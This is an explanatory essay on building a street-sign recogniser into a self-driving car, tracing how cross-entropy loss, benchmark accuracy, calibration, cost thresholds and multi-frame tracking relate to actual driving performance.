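# From training loss to driving performance: building a street-sign recogniser into a self-driving car

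## The sign recogniser, the car, and the two things being measured

Traffic-sign recognition is the task of identifying the road sign in a camera image. Car makers have sold vehicles that read speed-limit signs since the late 2000s, mostly to show the current limit on the dashboard. A self-driving car must also act on the signs it recognises, for example by stopping at a stop sign. Most current systems use a neural network, a large formula whose adjustable numbers (its weights) a training procedure tunes on example images. LeCun (2026), a pioneer of the convolutional network, the type long dominant for images, recalls that such networks took over image recognition in 2013. Within a few years they were used in automatic emergency braking, which is now mandatory in Europe.

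Suppose an engineering team trains a network to recognise street signs and then builds it into a self-driving car. Two numbers measure the team's work. One is the loss, which training reduces and which depends only on the network's outputs and the labels of a fixed set of pictures. The other is the task reward, which measures how well the car drives, judged by whether it arrives safely, lawfully and in reasonable time. Neither number appears in the formula for the other, since training involves no driving and the signs on the road come without labels.

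### Training the recogniser

The recogniser is trained on images, each labelled with the sign it shows, such as a stop sign or a 30 km/h limit. For each image, the network outputs one score per type of sign, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper on finding the parts of a network that produce a given output, uses a small recogniser of this kind as a test case. That recogniser takes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and passes it through two layers of small filters that respond to local patterns, with 16 filters in the first layer and 32 in the second. This produces 2,048 numbers, which the next layer reduces to 128 and the last to 43 scores, one for each class of sign. The network has about 273,000 weights, which is very small by present standards.

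To adjust the weights, the procedure needs a number for how bad the current probabilities are. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th image, yᵢ its label, θ the weights, N the number of images, and p the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 on a picture of a stop sign, that picture contributes −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The contribution rises to 0.693 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.605 at 0.01, so confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. A network that spread its probability evenly over 43 classes would have a loss of ln 43, or about 3.76, which is roughly the loss of an untrained network.

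*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points to a mathematical result that singles out the logarithm for scoring predictions. No comparable result exists for scoring a drive. The logarithmic rule is the one that makes it best to report one's true probabilities and also gives the same total when someone splits a prediction into steps. Suppose a network gives 0.9 to "some speed limit" and, given that, 0.8 to "30". The losses for the two steps are 0.105 and 0.223, which add up to about 0.33. The joint probability is 0.72, and −ln 0.72 is also about 0.33.

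Training then lowers the loss by gradient descent, which computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight a small step downhill, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step. The slope with respect to a class's output score is the probability given to that class, minus one if the class is correct. If a picture of a stop sign gets 0.7 for "stop" and 0.2 for "give way", the update pushes the "stop" score up in proportion to 0.3 and the "give way" score down in proportion to 0.2. The chain rule of calculus carries these corrections back through the layers to the weights. The procedure repeats this over many batches of images, usually for many passes through the collection, and the updates use no information about braking, junctions or passengers.

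A network with enough weights can reach a low loss by memorising its training images, which doesn't help it recognise signs in new ones. Engineers therefore keep part of the collection out of training as a test set and score the finished network on it.

### The German benchmark

The best-known public test of sign recognisers is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which was used in a competition at a neural-network conference in 2011. Its makers, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, describe in *Man vs. Computer* (2012) how they recorded about ten hours of video while driving in Germany in daylight in March, October and November 2010. They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes, then discarded every sign with fewer than 30 images and every class with fewer than nine signs. They kept 30 images of each remaining sign, evenly spaced along the car's approach.

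That left 51,840 images in 43 classes. (The distributed files contain one fewer. *Total Recall* (2018), a later paper on sign recognition, reports 39,209 for training and 12,630 for testing.) Because the 30 views of each sign look much alike, Stallkamp and his co-authors kept them together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a network could have scored well on the test by remembering individual signs. At 30 views per sign, the 12,630 test images show only 421 different signs, a smaller sample of German roads than the number of images suggests.

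The winning entry, a committee of convolutional networks, classified 99.46% of the test images correctly. The organisers also had 32 people classify the same images, about 400 each, and they averaged 98.84%. The organisers then tested eight people on a smaller set and had the best of them classify the entire test set over several sessions. That person scored 99.22%. The committee's lead over this person is statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p ≈ 0.014). The same person beat every other program in the final comparison, including a second convolutional network, which scored 98.31%.

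This "better than human" result may not carry over to driving. The people were looking at small, clipped, often blurred pictures on a screen, and Stallkamp and colleagues point out that the set-up was unfamiliar and unlike real traffic. People and the committee also made different kinds of mistakes. More than 70% of the best person's errors were on speed-limit signs, mostly where low resolution made the digits hard to tell apart. Over 15% of the committee's errors were on a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, in frames so overexposed that its yellow centre had nearly vanished. People generally have no trouble with that sign, because no other has its shape. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), the winning team's own account, reports 68 errors in total and says the network's second choice was correct in over 80% of them. The competition gave no credit for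 second choices and counted all mistakes equally, on the grounds that every sign is equally important.

The benchmark leaves little room for higher scores. The top entry on the official leaderboard, the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Results* page, scored 99.71%. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.9% from a modern convolutional network and describes the possible improvements as saturated. The same network scored between 87% and 89% on the paper's own computer-generated pictures of the same 43 classes, and 77% on another synthetic collection. The 99.9% therefore depends on the test set as well as the network.

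Newer tests cover a wider range of signs. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, merged collections from around the world into 1.27 million images (some of them altered copies) in 454 classes. The best model in their main comparison reached 95.3%, and one they trained with written descriptions of scenes and traffic rules reached 97.0%. They caution that high benchmark accuracy may not carry over to real roads. *SignReasoner* (2026) tests complex signs, such as direction boards and lane or construction notices, where a class name isn't enough and the model has to explain the sign's message. The best open vision-language model it tested without extra training scored 68.0%. Those models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

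### The car as an agent

Inside the car, the recogniser becomes one component of an agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020), a survey, uses the textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. For a car, the actuators are the steering, the accelerator and the brakes.

*A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) puts the same idea into the standard mathematical model for acting on incomplete information, the partially observable Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state, which includes things no camera shows, such as a child behind a parked van. The car receives an observation, the readings of its sensors. It performs an action, say a steering angle and an acceleration. The world moves to a new state that depends partly on that action, and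 a number called the reward records how good the step was. The rule that leads from what the car has observed so far to its next action is its policy. Added up over time, the rewards make the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For a single trip, we can set γ to 1, so the task reward is the sum of the rewards. Suppose the car earns one point per kilometre, loses a tenth of a point per minute, and loses 20 points for each traffic violation, a penalty that someone had to choose. A drive of 12 kilometres in 20 minutes earns 10 points. The same drive with one missed stop sign earns −10, however many other signs the recogniser got right.

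Developers also choose the reward in real projects. NVIDIA's *Teaching a Self-Driving Car to Follow a Lane in Under 20 Minutes* describes a demonstration in which developers trained a real car on a private road. The reward consisted only of speed, and each run ended when the safety driver took over. The reward had no term for signs, so rules of the road could affect training only through the safety driver's judgement. *Tackling Real-World Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is closer to the case here. Its network outputs a steering angle and an acceleration, each with its own reward function. It receives a visual input plus five numbers: the road's speed limit, the car's speed, the ratio of the two, and its last two actions. On a public road, a map or a sign recogniser has to supply the speed limit, and if the supplied value is wrong, the policy will obey the wrong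 limit.

In a car made of separate parts, the recogniser's output has some way to go before it affects anything:

```
camera → recogniser → tracker → planner → controls
  ↑                                          │
  └──── the car moves, the view changes ─────┘
```

The camera captures whole street scenes, so software must first find the sign and cut it out. The benchmark skips this step because its images are already clipped, with one sign in each. The recogniser turns each clipping into probabilities. The tracker works out which clippings from successive frames show the same physical sign, which gives it many readings of that sign. In the German recordings, driving past a sign once produced between about 5 and 250 images. The planner combines the signs with other road users and the map to make a driving decision, such as braking now to stop at the line. The controls turn that decision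 into brake pressure and steering. Engineers compute the loss from the recogniser's output on still images, without running the other components, whereas the reward depends on the whole loop.

### Learning without acting

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis on the theory of agents that learn from rewards, sums up intelligence as learning plus acting. Learning means forming accurate beliefs and predictions. It is passive, in that the learner observes data without interfering with how the data are produced, and it "does not require a goal". Acting means selecting actions in pursuit of a goal.

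During training, the recogniser is entirely on the learning side. If it labels a stop sign "give way", the mistake doesn't change which image comes next. In the car, the same mistake can put the vehicle in the middle of a junction, which changes the next camera image.

In a loose sense, the recogniser has a goal, which is a low loss. But it can meet that goal entirely within the dataset, by matching its probabilities to the labels, and no state of any road counts as better or worse by that standard. If the planner were replaced with one that accelerates at stop signs, the recogniser's loss on the test set would be exactly the same.

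Leike also argues that the gap would remain even with unlimited computing power. Solomonoff induction, which weighs every computable explanation of the data and favours the simple ones, would then solve learning completely in theory, but how to act optimally would still be an open question. His agents must explore unknown environments, some with traps from which they cannot recover, whereas a car's engineers start with maps, a traffic code and a century of experience with braking. The difficulty he proves therefore does not apply directly to cars, but someone still has to add a goal before correct probabilities can determine what the car should do.

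### What people settled before training began

People chose the sign recogniser's classes before training began. A 30 sign and a 50 sign count as different although they look nearly the same, while a fresh 30 and a faded 30 count as the same although they may look quite different. This division comes from traffic law and reflects a judgement about which differences matter to a driver. The benchmark's makers also dropped 27 of their 70 classes for having too few examples, leaving 43, whereas Sielemann and colleagues cover 211 German classes. When a network with 43 outputs that add up to one sees a sign of a 44th kind, it will spread its probability over the wrong answers unless engineers provide an extra output for "something else".

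People also made the labels, with help from software, on the full camera images (the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Dataset* page calls the process semi-automatic). Two of the winning committee's errors came from inaccurate annotation that left the sign off-centre. People chose the images too, all taken on German roads in daylight by one camera with automatic exposure. The exposure matters because a washed-out sign accounts for many of the errors. *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, a forum post on theories of agents, remarks that roboticists select sensors and their firmware with care, and that such details can be viewed as facts about the world written into the machine by hand. The same is true of small decisions in training. Engineers often enlarge an image collection with mirrored copies, but Sielemann's team left that step out because they knew that mirroring changes the meaning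 of some signs, turning "turn left" into "turn right".

The loss was also a choice. Cross-entropy is a mathematically well-founded measure of prediction, but in its plain form it penalises a harmless mix-up and a dangerous one equally if the correct class gets the same probability. The last choice is how to use the output, which the benchmark doesn't specify. With the same weights and the same loss, a team could send the probabilities to a dashboard icon, where a misread limit is a nuisance, or to a planner that brakes in response to them.

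If people made these choices well, a lower loss will often go with better driving, because a car that obeys speed limits usually drives better when it can tell 30 from 50 more reliably. But this depends on the classes, the images, the planner and the roads, and gradient descent uses only the labelled images. That leaves open what makes a lower loss produce a higher reward, and who makes sure that it does.

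## What a low loss guarantees about a single decision

A low loss guarantees something about driving if the situation is simple enough. Suppose the car encounters one sign and makes one decision about it, on roads where the signs look like those in the dataset and occur in the same proportions. Real roads differ from any dataset, but that is a separate problem. Let L be the average cross-entropy loss on new pictures from that mix, which engineers can estimate with a test set.

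### From loss to error rate

The recogniser's top choice is the class to which it gives the highest probability. When the top choice is wrong, some wrong class has at least as much probability as the true one. The two together cannot exceed one, so the true class has at most 1/2, and the picture adds at least −ln(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.693, to the total loss. Pictures that the network gets right add zero or more. If a fraction e of the pictures goes wrong, the average loss is therefore at least e · ln 2, which gives

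e ≤ L / ln 2

A loss of 0.01 thus guarantees an error rate of at most 1.44%. If the worst mistake reduces the driving reward by 1,000 units and a correct reading doesn't reduce it, the expected reduction is at most 14.4 units per sign. This holds for any network with this loss, regardless of how it was trained.

The bound is also far too loose to show that a car is safe. At a loss of 0.01, it allows 144 mistakes in 10,000 signs, all of the worst kind. To guarantee a cost below one unit per sign, the loss would have to fall below 0.0007. The bound is exact only for an unusual network that is completely certain whenever it is right and splits its probability evenly between two classes whenever it is wrong. If a network gave the true class a probability of 0.01 at each mistake, every mistake would add 4.605 to the total loss, so an average loss of 0.01 would allow an error rate of only 0.22%.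 The average doesn't show which of these networks the team has or which signs it confuses, so the calculation has to use the worst case.

Unreadable pictures weaken the guarantee further. If glare has wiped out some signs, even the best possible recogniser will have a loss well above zero, and L/ln 2 may come out at 20% or 30%. Learning theorists therefore compare a network with the best achievable one. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, proved that

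excess error ≤ √(2 · excess loss)

where "excess" means the amount above the best achievable value. The formula takes this simple form if the type of network is rich enough to include the ideal predictor, and otherwise extra terms come in. An excess loss of 0.01 allows an excess error of up to 14 percentage points, and halving that figure means cutting the excess loss to a quarter. Mao and her co-authors also show that no better general bound of this kind exists, up to the approximation that produces the square root. Even so, their result was an advance. Earlier theory promised only that a perfect minimiser, chosen from all possible functions, would also make the fewest errors. As *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) explains, the older routes to a guarantee from limited data either left the training loss out of account or did not compare the network's error with that of the best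 network of its type.

None of these bounds implies that the network with the lower loss makes fewer errors. *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* (2018) describes this limitation as common to all training that uses a stand-in for the error rate. For example, suppose two networks classify the same 100 pictures. The first gets 99 right with a probability of 0.9 each and gives the true class 0.01 on the last, so its loss is 0.150. The second gets 97 right with a probability of 0.99 each and gives the true class 0.4 on the other three. Its loss is 0.037, about a quarter of the first network's, although it makes three times as many errors.

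### When the less accurate recogniser drives better

The error rate is itself a poor guide if mistakes differ in cost. Suppose a car passes 10,000 signs, of which 1,000 are stop signs, and the planner acts on the recogniser's top choice. Missing a stop sign costs 1,000 units on average, and stopping where there is no stop sign costs 10. The team can choose between two recognisers:

| | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
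|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 98% |
| Missed stop signs | 50 | 5 |
| False stops | 0 | 195 |
| Total cost | 50,000 | 6,950 |

B makes four times as many errors as A, but its penalty is about a seventh of A's. This result doesn't depend on the exact penalties chosen. If a missed stop carries a penalty of 1,000 units, A becomes the better choice only when the penalty for a false stop exceeds about 231. A false stop could be that serious on a fast road with a lorry close behind, so the choice of recogniser depends partly on where the car drives.

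Accuracy doesn't show the difference between A and B because it combines the two kinds of error. A misses 5% of stop signs but never brakes falsely at other signs, while B misses 0.5% of stop signs and brakes falsely at 2.2% of other signs. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021), a draft of UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, called for manufacturers to provide at least the false-negative and false-positive rates as evidence that perception works acceptably.

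A and B are invented, and the gap between real recognisers looks much smaller. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, graded every possible confusion among the 43 German sign classes as harmless, minor or severe, with scores of 0, 1 and 10. They trained three networks and combined their votes under six different rules. On half of the German test set, the most accurate combination classified 98.50% of the pictures correctly and made 13 severe errors and 42 minor ones. Another combination, which gave more weight to the networks with less risky mistakes, was slightly less accurate, at 98.40%, but made only 11 severe errors and 24 minor ones. The difference of two severe errors could easily be chance. Among the three individual networks, the more accurate one always made fewer severe errors (45, 20 and 17, at accuracies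 of 94.2%, 97.4% and 98.1%).

Their grading is also debatable. It treats misreading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit as severe, but misreading one as "go right" as harmless. In the example above, both are missed stops with a penalty of 1,000 units each. Someone has to decide how severe each error is before anyone can call one recogniser safer than another, and the training images don't provide the answer.

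### The case for minimising the plain loss

Someone who favours plain loss minimisation can reasonably reply that A did badly because the planner used only the top choice and discarded the rest of the output. Cross-entropy training aims to make the probabilities themselves correct, and a planner with correct probabilities can decide well no matter how serious each kind of error is.

The reply rests on the fact that true probabilities get the best average score under cross-entropy, which makes it what statisticians call a proper scoring rule. For a single yes-or-no question this takes two lines to check. Suppose that among pictures of a certain kind a fraction q really show a stop sign, and the network gives "stop" the probability p on each of them. The average loss is

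−q · ln p − (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)

The slope of the expected loss with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. Any other value of p gives a higher loss. With unlimited data and perfect training, a network flexible enough to treat each kind of picture separately would therefore output the true probabilities, and its training would not require any information about how harmful a missed stop is.

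The planner can then bring in the costs. If it drives on, the expected cost is 1,000p. If it stops, the expected cost is 10(1 − p). Stopping is cheaper when

p > 10 / 1,010 ≈ 0.0099

so the car should stop whenever the probability of a stop sign exceeds about 1%, even if some other sign is far more likely. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general form of this threshold and a more familiar case of the same logic: a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

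Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points, a mistake he finds in a well-known set of loan data. The same mistake is easy to make here. If the 10 units for a false stop are lost time, the car loses the same time at a real stop sign, so the comparison becomes 1,000p against 10. That moves the threshold from 0.99% to exactly 1%, which hardly matters, but the mistake could change decisions if the costs were closer together.

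The rule can make recogniser A better than B. Suppose A gave "stop" a probability of 0.2 on each of the 50 stop signs it missed and on 200 other signs that it classified correctly. These probabilities are accurate, since 50 of the 250 signs are stop signs. If A is clear about all the rest, a planner with the 1% threshold stops at all 250. It misses no stop signs and makes 200 false stops, for a total of 2,000 units, compared with 6,950 for B. A's network weights and its accuracy of 99.5% are unchanged.

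*On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) points out that calibrated probabilities also let a team set the penalties for mistakes after training, so it can change the penalty for a false stop without changing the network. The alternative is to build the penalties into training, for instance by weighting the loss or changing the mix of examples. By Elkan's formula, a team that wanted its recogniser's ordinary 50% cut-off to work like a 1% cut-off would keep only one in every hundred pictures that don't show a stop sign. Elkan advises against such rebalancing for the methods he studied (decision trees and Bayesian classifiers, not neural networks). He recommends learning from the data as given and then using the probabilities to compute the best decision.

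Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, give the argument its most striking form. They explain that cross-entropy is already a sum of decision costs, taken over every possible trade-off between mistakes. With two classes, imagine a whole range of planners, one for each threshold t between 0 and 1. The planner with threshold t pays 1/t for a missed stop and 1/(1 − t) for a false one, which are costs that make t the right threshold for it. Now show them all a real stop sign to which the network gives probability p. Those with thresholds above p drive past it, and their costs add up to

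∫ₚ¹ dt/t = −ln p

which is exactly the cross-entropy loss for that picture. A lower loss therefore means lower costs, totalled over all these planners. The link also runs the other way. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) restates a result that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1971: a scoring rule is proper exactly when it is the loss of some decision-maker who acts on the forecast.

### Why the average loss says little about the 1% threshold

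The car, however, has only one planner, and its threshold is 0.99%. Thresholds below 2% make up a fiftieth of the range that cross-entropy covers, so a network can have a low cross-entropy overall and still perform badly in that range.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 signs are very dirty and 2 of these are stop signs, but the network gives each of the 100 a 0.5% probability of being a stop sign instead of the correct 2%. The planner drives past all of them and misses two stops, for a penalty of 2,000 units. With the correct probability, it would have stopped at all 100, for a penalty of 980 units from 98 false stops. The mistake adds 1,020 units to the penalty but only about 0.00013 to the average loss. If the network also raised its probability for the correct class from 0.995 to 0.996 on the clear signs, the loss would fall by about 0.001, nearly eight times as much, without changing any of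 the planner's decisions. A team that tracked only the loss would then see an improvement, even though the planner's decisions had become worse overall.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves a general rule for decisions between two options. A wrong probability does no harm unless it puts the planner on the wrong side of the threshold. If it does, the harm is proportional to the distance between the true frequency and the threshold. In the example that is 1,010 × (0.02 − 0.0099), or 10.2 units for each of the 100 dirty signs. A network that gives 60% to signs that are stop signs 90% of the time is badly miscalibrated, but this planner would still make the right decision because both figures are above its threshold.

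*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) measured a parallel case in weather forecasting. It compared a conventional forecasting system with a machine-learning one on three tasks: deciding when to protect crops from frost, when to protect people from heat, and how much wind power to promise in advance. The simulated users always took the action with the lowest expected cost. Better scores on standard forecast measures did not reliably lead to lower decision costs, and the ranking of the two systems could change even between similar tasks. Raeth and Ludwig found no published cost functions and made up their own, so the study doesn't show what real farmers lose. It does show that the ranking of two good probabilistic forecasters can change when the costs change.

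They also use a check called decision calibration, which would suit a car. It compares the penalty predicted for a planner's decisions with the penalty that results. At the dirty signs above, the predicted penalty is 5 units each time the car drives on, but the actual penalty is 20. An engineer who logged both numbers would notice the problem, though it would hardly change the average loss.

Even when a network's probabilities match the observed frequencies, they can lead to poor decisions. Suppose the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.9% on each of 100 pictures, and 0.9% is the correct average. But ten of the pictures show part of an eight-sided outline, and for those the chance is 9%, while for the other 90 it is zero. The planner drives past all 100 at an expected cost of 900 units. If the network told the two groups apart, the planner would stop at the ten, and the expected cost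 would be 91. Perez-Lebel and his co-authors call this variation within a group the grouping loss. Correcting the probabilities after training can't remove it, because the network gives the same output for all 100 pictures. Engineers could look for such groups if they knew the conditions in which each picture was taken, but the German benchmark doesn't record the weather or other circumstances. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) had to add rain, darkness, dirt and six other defects to the images artificially.

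Calibration alone is not enough either. Ferrer and Ramos point out that a system can be perfectly calibrated but useless if it ignores its input and always gives the overall frequencies. In the example, such a recogniser would give "stop" a probability of 10% at every sign, so the planner would stop at every sign, at a cost of 90,000 units, which is worse than A. Ferrer and Ramos therefore argue for comparing systems by proper scores and using calibration measures only to find and repair faults. This advice is sound when the costs are unknown or vary from user to user. A team that knows its costs can compute the cost of the planner's decisions on the test set, which is itself a proper score.

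### How well calibrated are real networks?

The case for the plain loss assumed unlimited data and perfect training. Real networks give less accurate probabilities. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) sorted test pictures into 15 groups by the network's confidence in its top choice, then compared each group's average confidence with the share the network got right. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. It was between 4 and 10 percentage points for most of the networks and datasets they tried, usually because the networks were overconfident.

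In their explanation, once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further mainly by raising its confidence. That confidence is too high on new images. In one of their training runs, the loss on test images got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision-making models, concludes that a proper objective does not by itself guarantee a well-calibrated result.

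The usual fix is temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the network's output scores by one number, T, before the softmax, and choose the T that gives the lowest loss on images held out from training. In the worst case in the 2017 study, this cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Scaling never changes the network's top choice, so accuracy stays the same, but it can change a planner's decisions a great deal. With two classes and T = 1.5, a probability of 0.1% becomes 0.99%, which is just enough to reach the threshold for stopping.

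Newer networks often err in the opposite direction. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three recent designs and three older ones on a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and found the recent ones underconfident. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was right 86.2% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.094. The Vision Transformer, an older network, was right 81.8% of the time, with an error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the errors to 0.016 and 0.021. An underconfident network tends to leave too much probability on the classes it rejects, so a planner with a 1% threshold would probably brake too often, which is safer than braking too rarely but still noticeable to passengers and the drivers behind.

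It is uncertain how far such figures apply to road signs. The closest case in the 2017 study is a collection of cropped house numbers, which, like road signs, are small pictures classified with few errors. The calibration error there was only 0.44% before any correction. On German signs, the classifier in *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2021) was well calibrated, but only on test images drawn in the same way as its training data. *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (2024) describes a method for bounding the probabilities. After 1,000 training images of ten German signs, the bounds were too wide to be of much use. After 10,000 they were far narrower, but the method still could not give a reliable probability for at least one sign.

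A more basic problem with all these calibration errors is that they measure the network's confidence only in its top choice. When "stop" has a probability of 1%, it is almost never the top choice, so the standard measure leaves out the number the planner acts on. Applying the same method to the "stop" probabilities wouldn't help much. With 15 equal intervals, the lowest runs from 0 to 6.7% and groups signs the car should pass with signs where it should stop. Errors in opposite directions within an interval can also cancel out, and *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that such grouping tends to make calibration look better than it is.

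Collecting enough evidence near 1% is also hard. Among 1,000 different signs that each have a 1% chance of being a stop sign, one would expect ten stop signs, give or take three. The German test set has 421 signs, and few of them are doubtful in this way, so it cannot establish whether the signs to which a network gives a 1% chance of being stop signs turn out to be stop signs 1% or 2% of the time.

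### What the label leaves out

Even a network that solves all these problems and gives the true probability of every label may not provide what the planner needs. The label records only which sign is in the picture, not whether the car must stop there. If 200 of 1,000 visible stop signs govern side roads, a recogniser with zero loss will still give all 1,000 a probability of 1 of being stop signs. The planner will then make 200 false stops, for a total penalty of 2,000 units, even though the recogniser has made no errors.

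Lanes raise the same problem on a larger scale. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of regional traffic knowledge, includes the American signals that hang above individual lanes, where a green arrow opens the lane below and a red X closes it. A network can recognise the X perfectly without determining whether the car is in the closed lane. Some datasets now record part of this missing information. According to *Reasoning to Regulate* (2026), the OpenLane-V2 dataset gives each sign a single category and links it to lanes, and MapDR adds the driving rule in structured form. With labels like these, the argument from proper scoring rules also applies to the more useful question of which signs and rules apply to which lanes.

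If a network only names signs, another part of the system has to work out which road each sign applies to and what it requires. *Navigational Rule Derivation* (2016) describes an algorithm that finds the road by simulating a driver approaching a junction. Its first approach, which relied on what lay within the simulated driver's field of view, produced many spurious rules. The improved version could not yet handle several lanes or speed limits, which a driver has to remember until another sign ends them. In a road test by Zhao and colleagues, one network named the category of each of 34 signs, and a second model wrote out the rule from the sign's image and a short description of the scene. For a bicycle-lane sign, the rule was that motor vehicles must keep out of that lane.

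A label can also imply more certainty than the evidence supports. If seven people read a faded sign as 30 and three read it as 80, a majority vote records it as 30. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the usual calibration methods treat these labels as certain. A network calibrated against majority votes could therefore give 30 a probability close to 1 on pictures like this, and a planner using that probability would not account for the disagreement when comparing the risks of driving too slowly and too fast.

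Teams can keep the individual votes, add lanes and rules, and write down when a sign counts. Each addition requires someone to foresee that a driving decision will depend on it. Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*, discusses the same problem for road users such as cars and pedestrians. A correct detection can be unsafe if the system misjudges the object's speed, and a missed object can be harmless if it is far enough away. He thinks it is probably impossible to write all the conditions for safe driving into a test of detections in advance, because public roads are too complex and too open to new situations.

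## How the rest of the car corrects or magnifies recognition errors

The calculations so far assumed that the car gets one picture of each sign and one chance to act on it. In traffic, the camera photographs a sign many times as the car approaches, and several programs process the readings before the car brakes. These programs can remove most of the recogniser's errors, but they can also turn an error of a few centimetres into a collision. The same recogniser, with the same loss, may therefore be harmless in one car and dangerous in another.

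### From first sight to the brakes

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h with a camera that takes 20 pictures a second, and its software first finds the sign at 45 metres. The car travels about 0.7 metres between pictures. With gentle braking, at 3.4 metres per second squared, it needs about 28 metres to stop, so the planner has to decide within about 24 pictures. Hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared, takes about 16 metres, which leaves time for about 42 pictures. Both estimates ignore delays in the software and the brakes. The sign is largest and clearest in the remaining pictures, but they come too late for the car to stop at the line. In the German benchmark's accuracy figure, they count as much as the early ones.

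The tracker usually starts a track, its record of one sign across pictures, only after several detections in a row, which filters out brief false alarms. It deletes the track after several misses in a row. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives the settings of some existing systems. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, needs four detections to start a track and six misses to delete it. Autoware.AI, an open-source system, needs three detections and five misses. One research system also starts a track after four detections but deletes it only after 40 misses. At 20 pictures a second, six misses last 0.3 seconds and 40 last two seconds. If a passing van hides the sign for one second, a car with Apollo's setting loses the track and has to find the sign again, while a car with the research setting keeps it. However, the research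 setting also keeps a tracked false sign for two seconds after its last detection.

Many systems also discard detections with low confidence. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, ran a simulated car whose software dropped every detected road user with a confidence below 0.3 and passed on only those it had tracked for four pictures in a row. A cut-off like this would prevent the planner with the 1% threshold from responding to signs with a confidence between 1% and 30%, however well calibrated the recogniser was, because the planner would never receive them.

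### Fifteen readings of one sign

Suppose the recogniser reads 95% of pictures correctly and the car takes a majority vote over 15 pictures of each sign. The vote can produce a wrong sign only if at least eight readings are wrong. If the errors are independent, like separate rolls of a die, the chance of that is

Σₖ₌₈¹⁵ C(15, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00000018

or about 1.8 in 10 million, where C(15, k) counts the ways to choose which k pictures are wrong.

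Now suppose that a branch hangs over one sign in 20, and that the recogniser misreads all 15 pictures of each obscured sign but reads every picture of the other signs correctly. Its accuracy per picture is still 95%, but the vote now fails for 1 sign in 20, which is no better than using a single picture. The error rate per sign is more than 250,000 times higher than in the previous case. The average loss can be identical in both cases, because it is averaged over pictures without regard to which sign they show.

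Even rare shared causes of error can account for most of the vote's failures. If they spoil every picture of one sign in 1,000, the vote fails on at least one sign in 1,000, over 5,000 times as often as it would if errors were independent. Voting among several networks, as Gao and colleagues did, doesn't remove this limit, because a branch that hides the sign hides it from all of them.

Real errors fall somewhere between independent and fully repeated from picture to picture, and one measurement puts them uncomfortably close to fully repeated. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, a network read series of ten pictures of German traffic signs with artificial defects. It misread 7.89% of the single pictures. A running majority vote reduced the error to 3.69% by the tenth picture, whereas independent errors at the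 average rate would have reduced it to 0.03% at most. The measured drop slightly overstates the effect of voting, because single readings also improve as the sign grows larger. Averaged over all ten positions, voting reduced the error from 7.89% to 5.57%. Some of the dependence between errors arose because the experimenters kept most of the added defects constant within a series, but dirt on a real sign also persists from one picture to the next.

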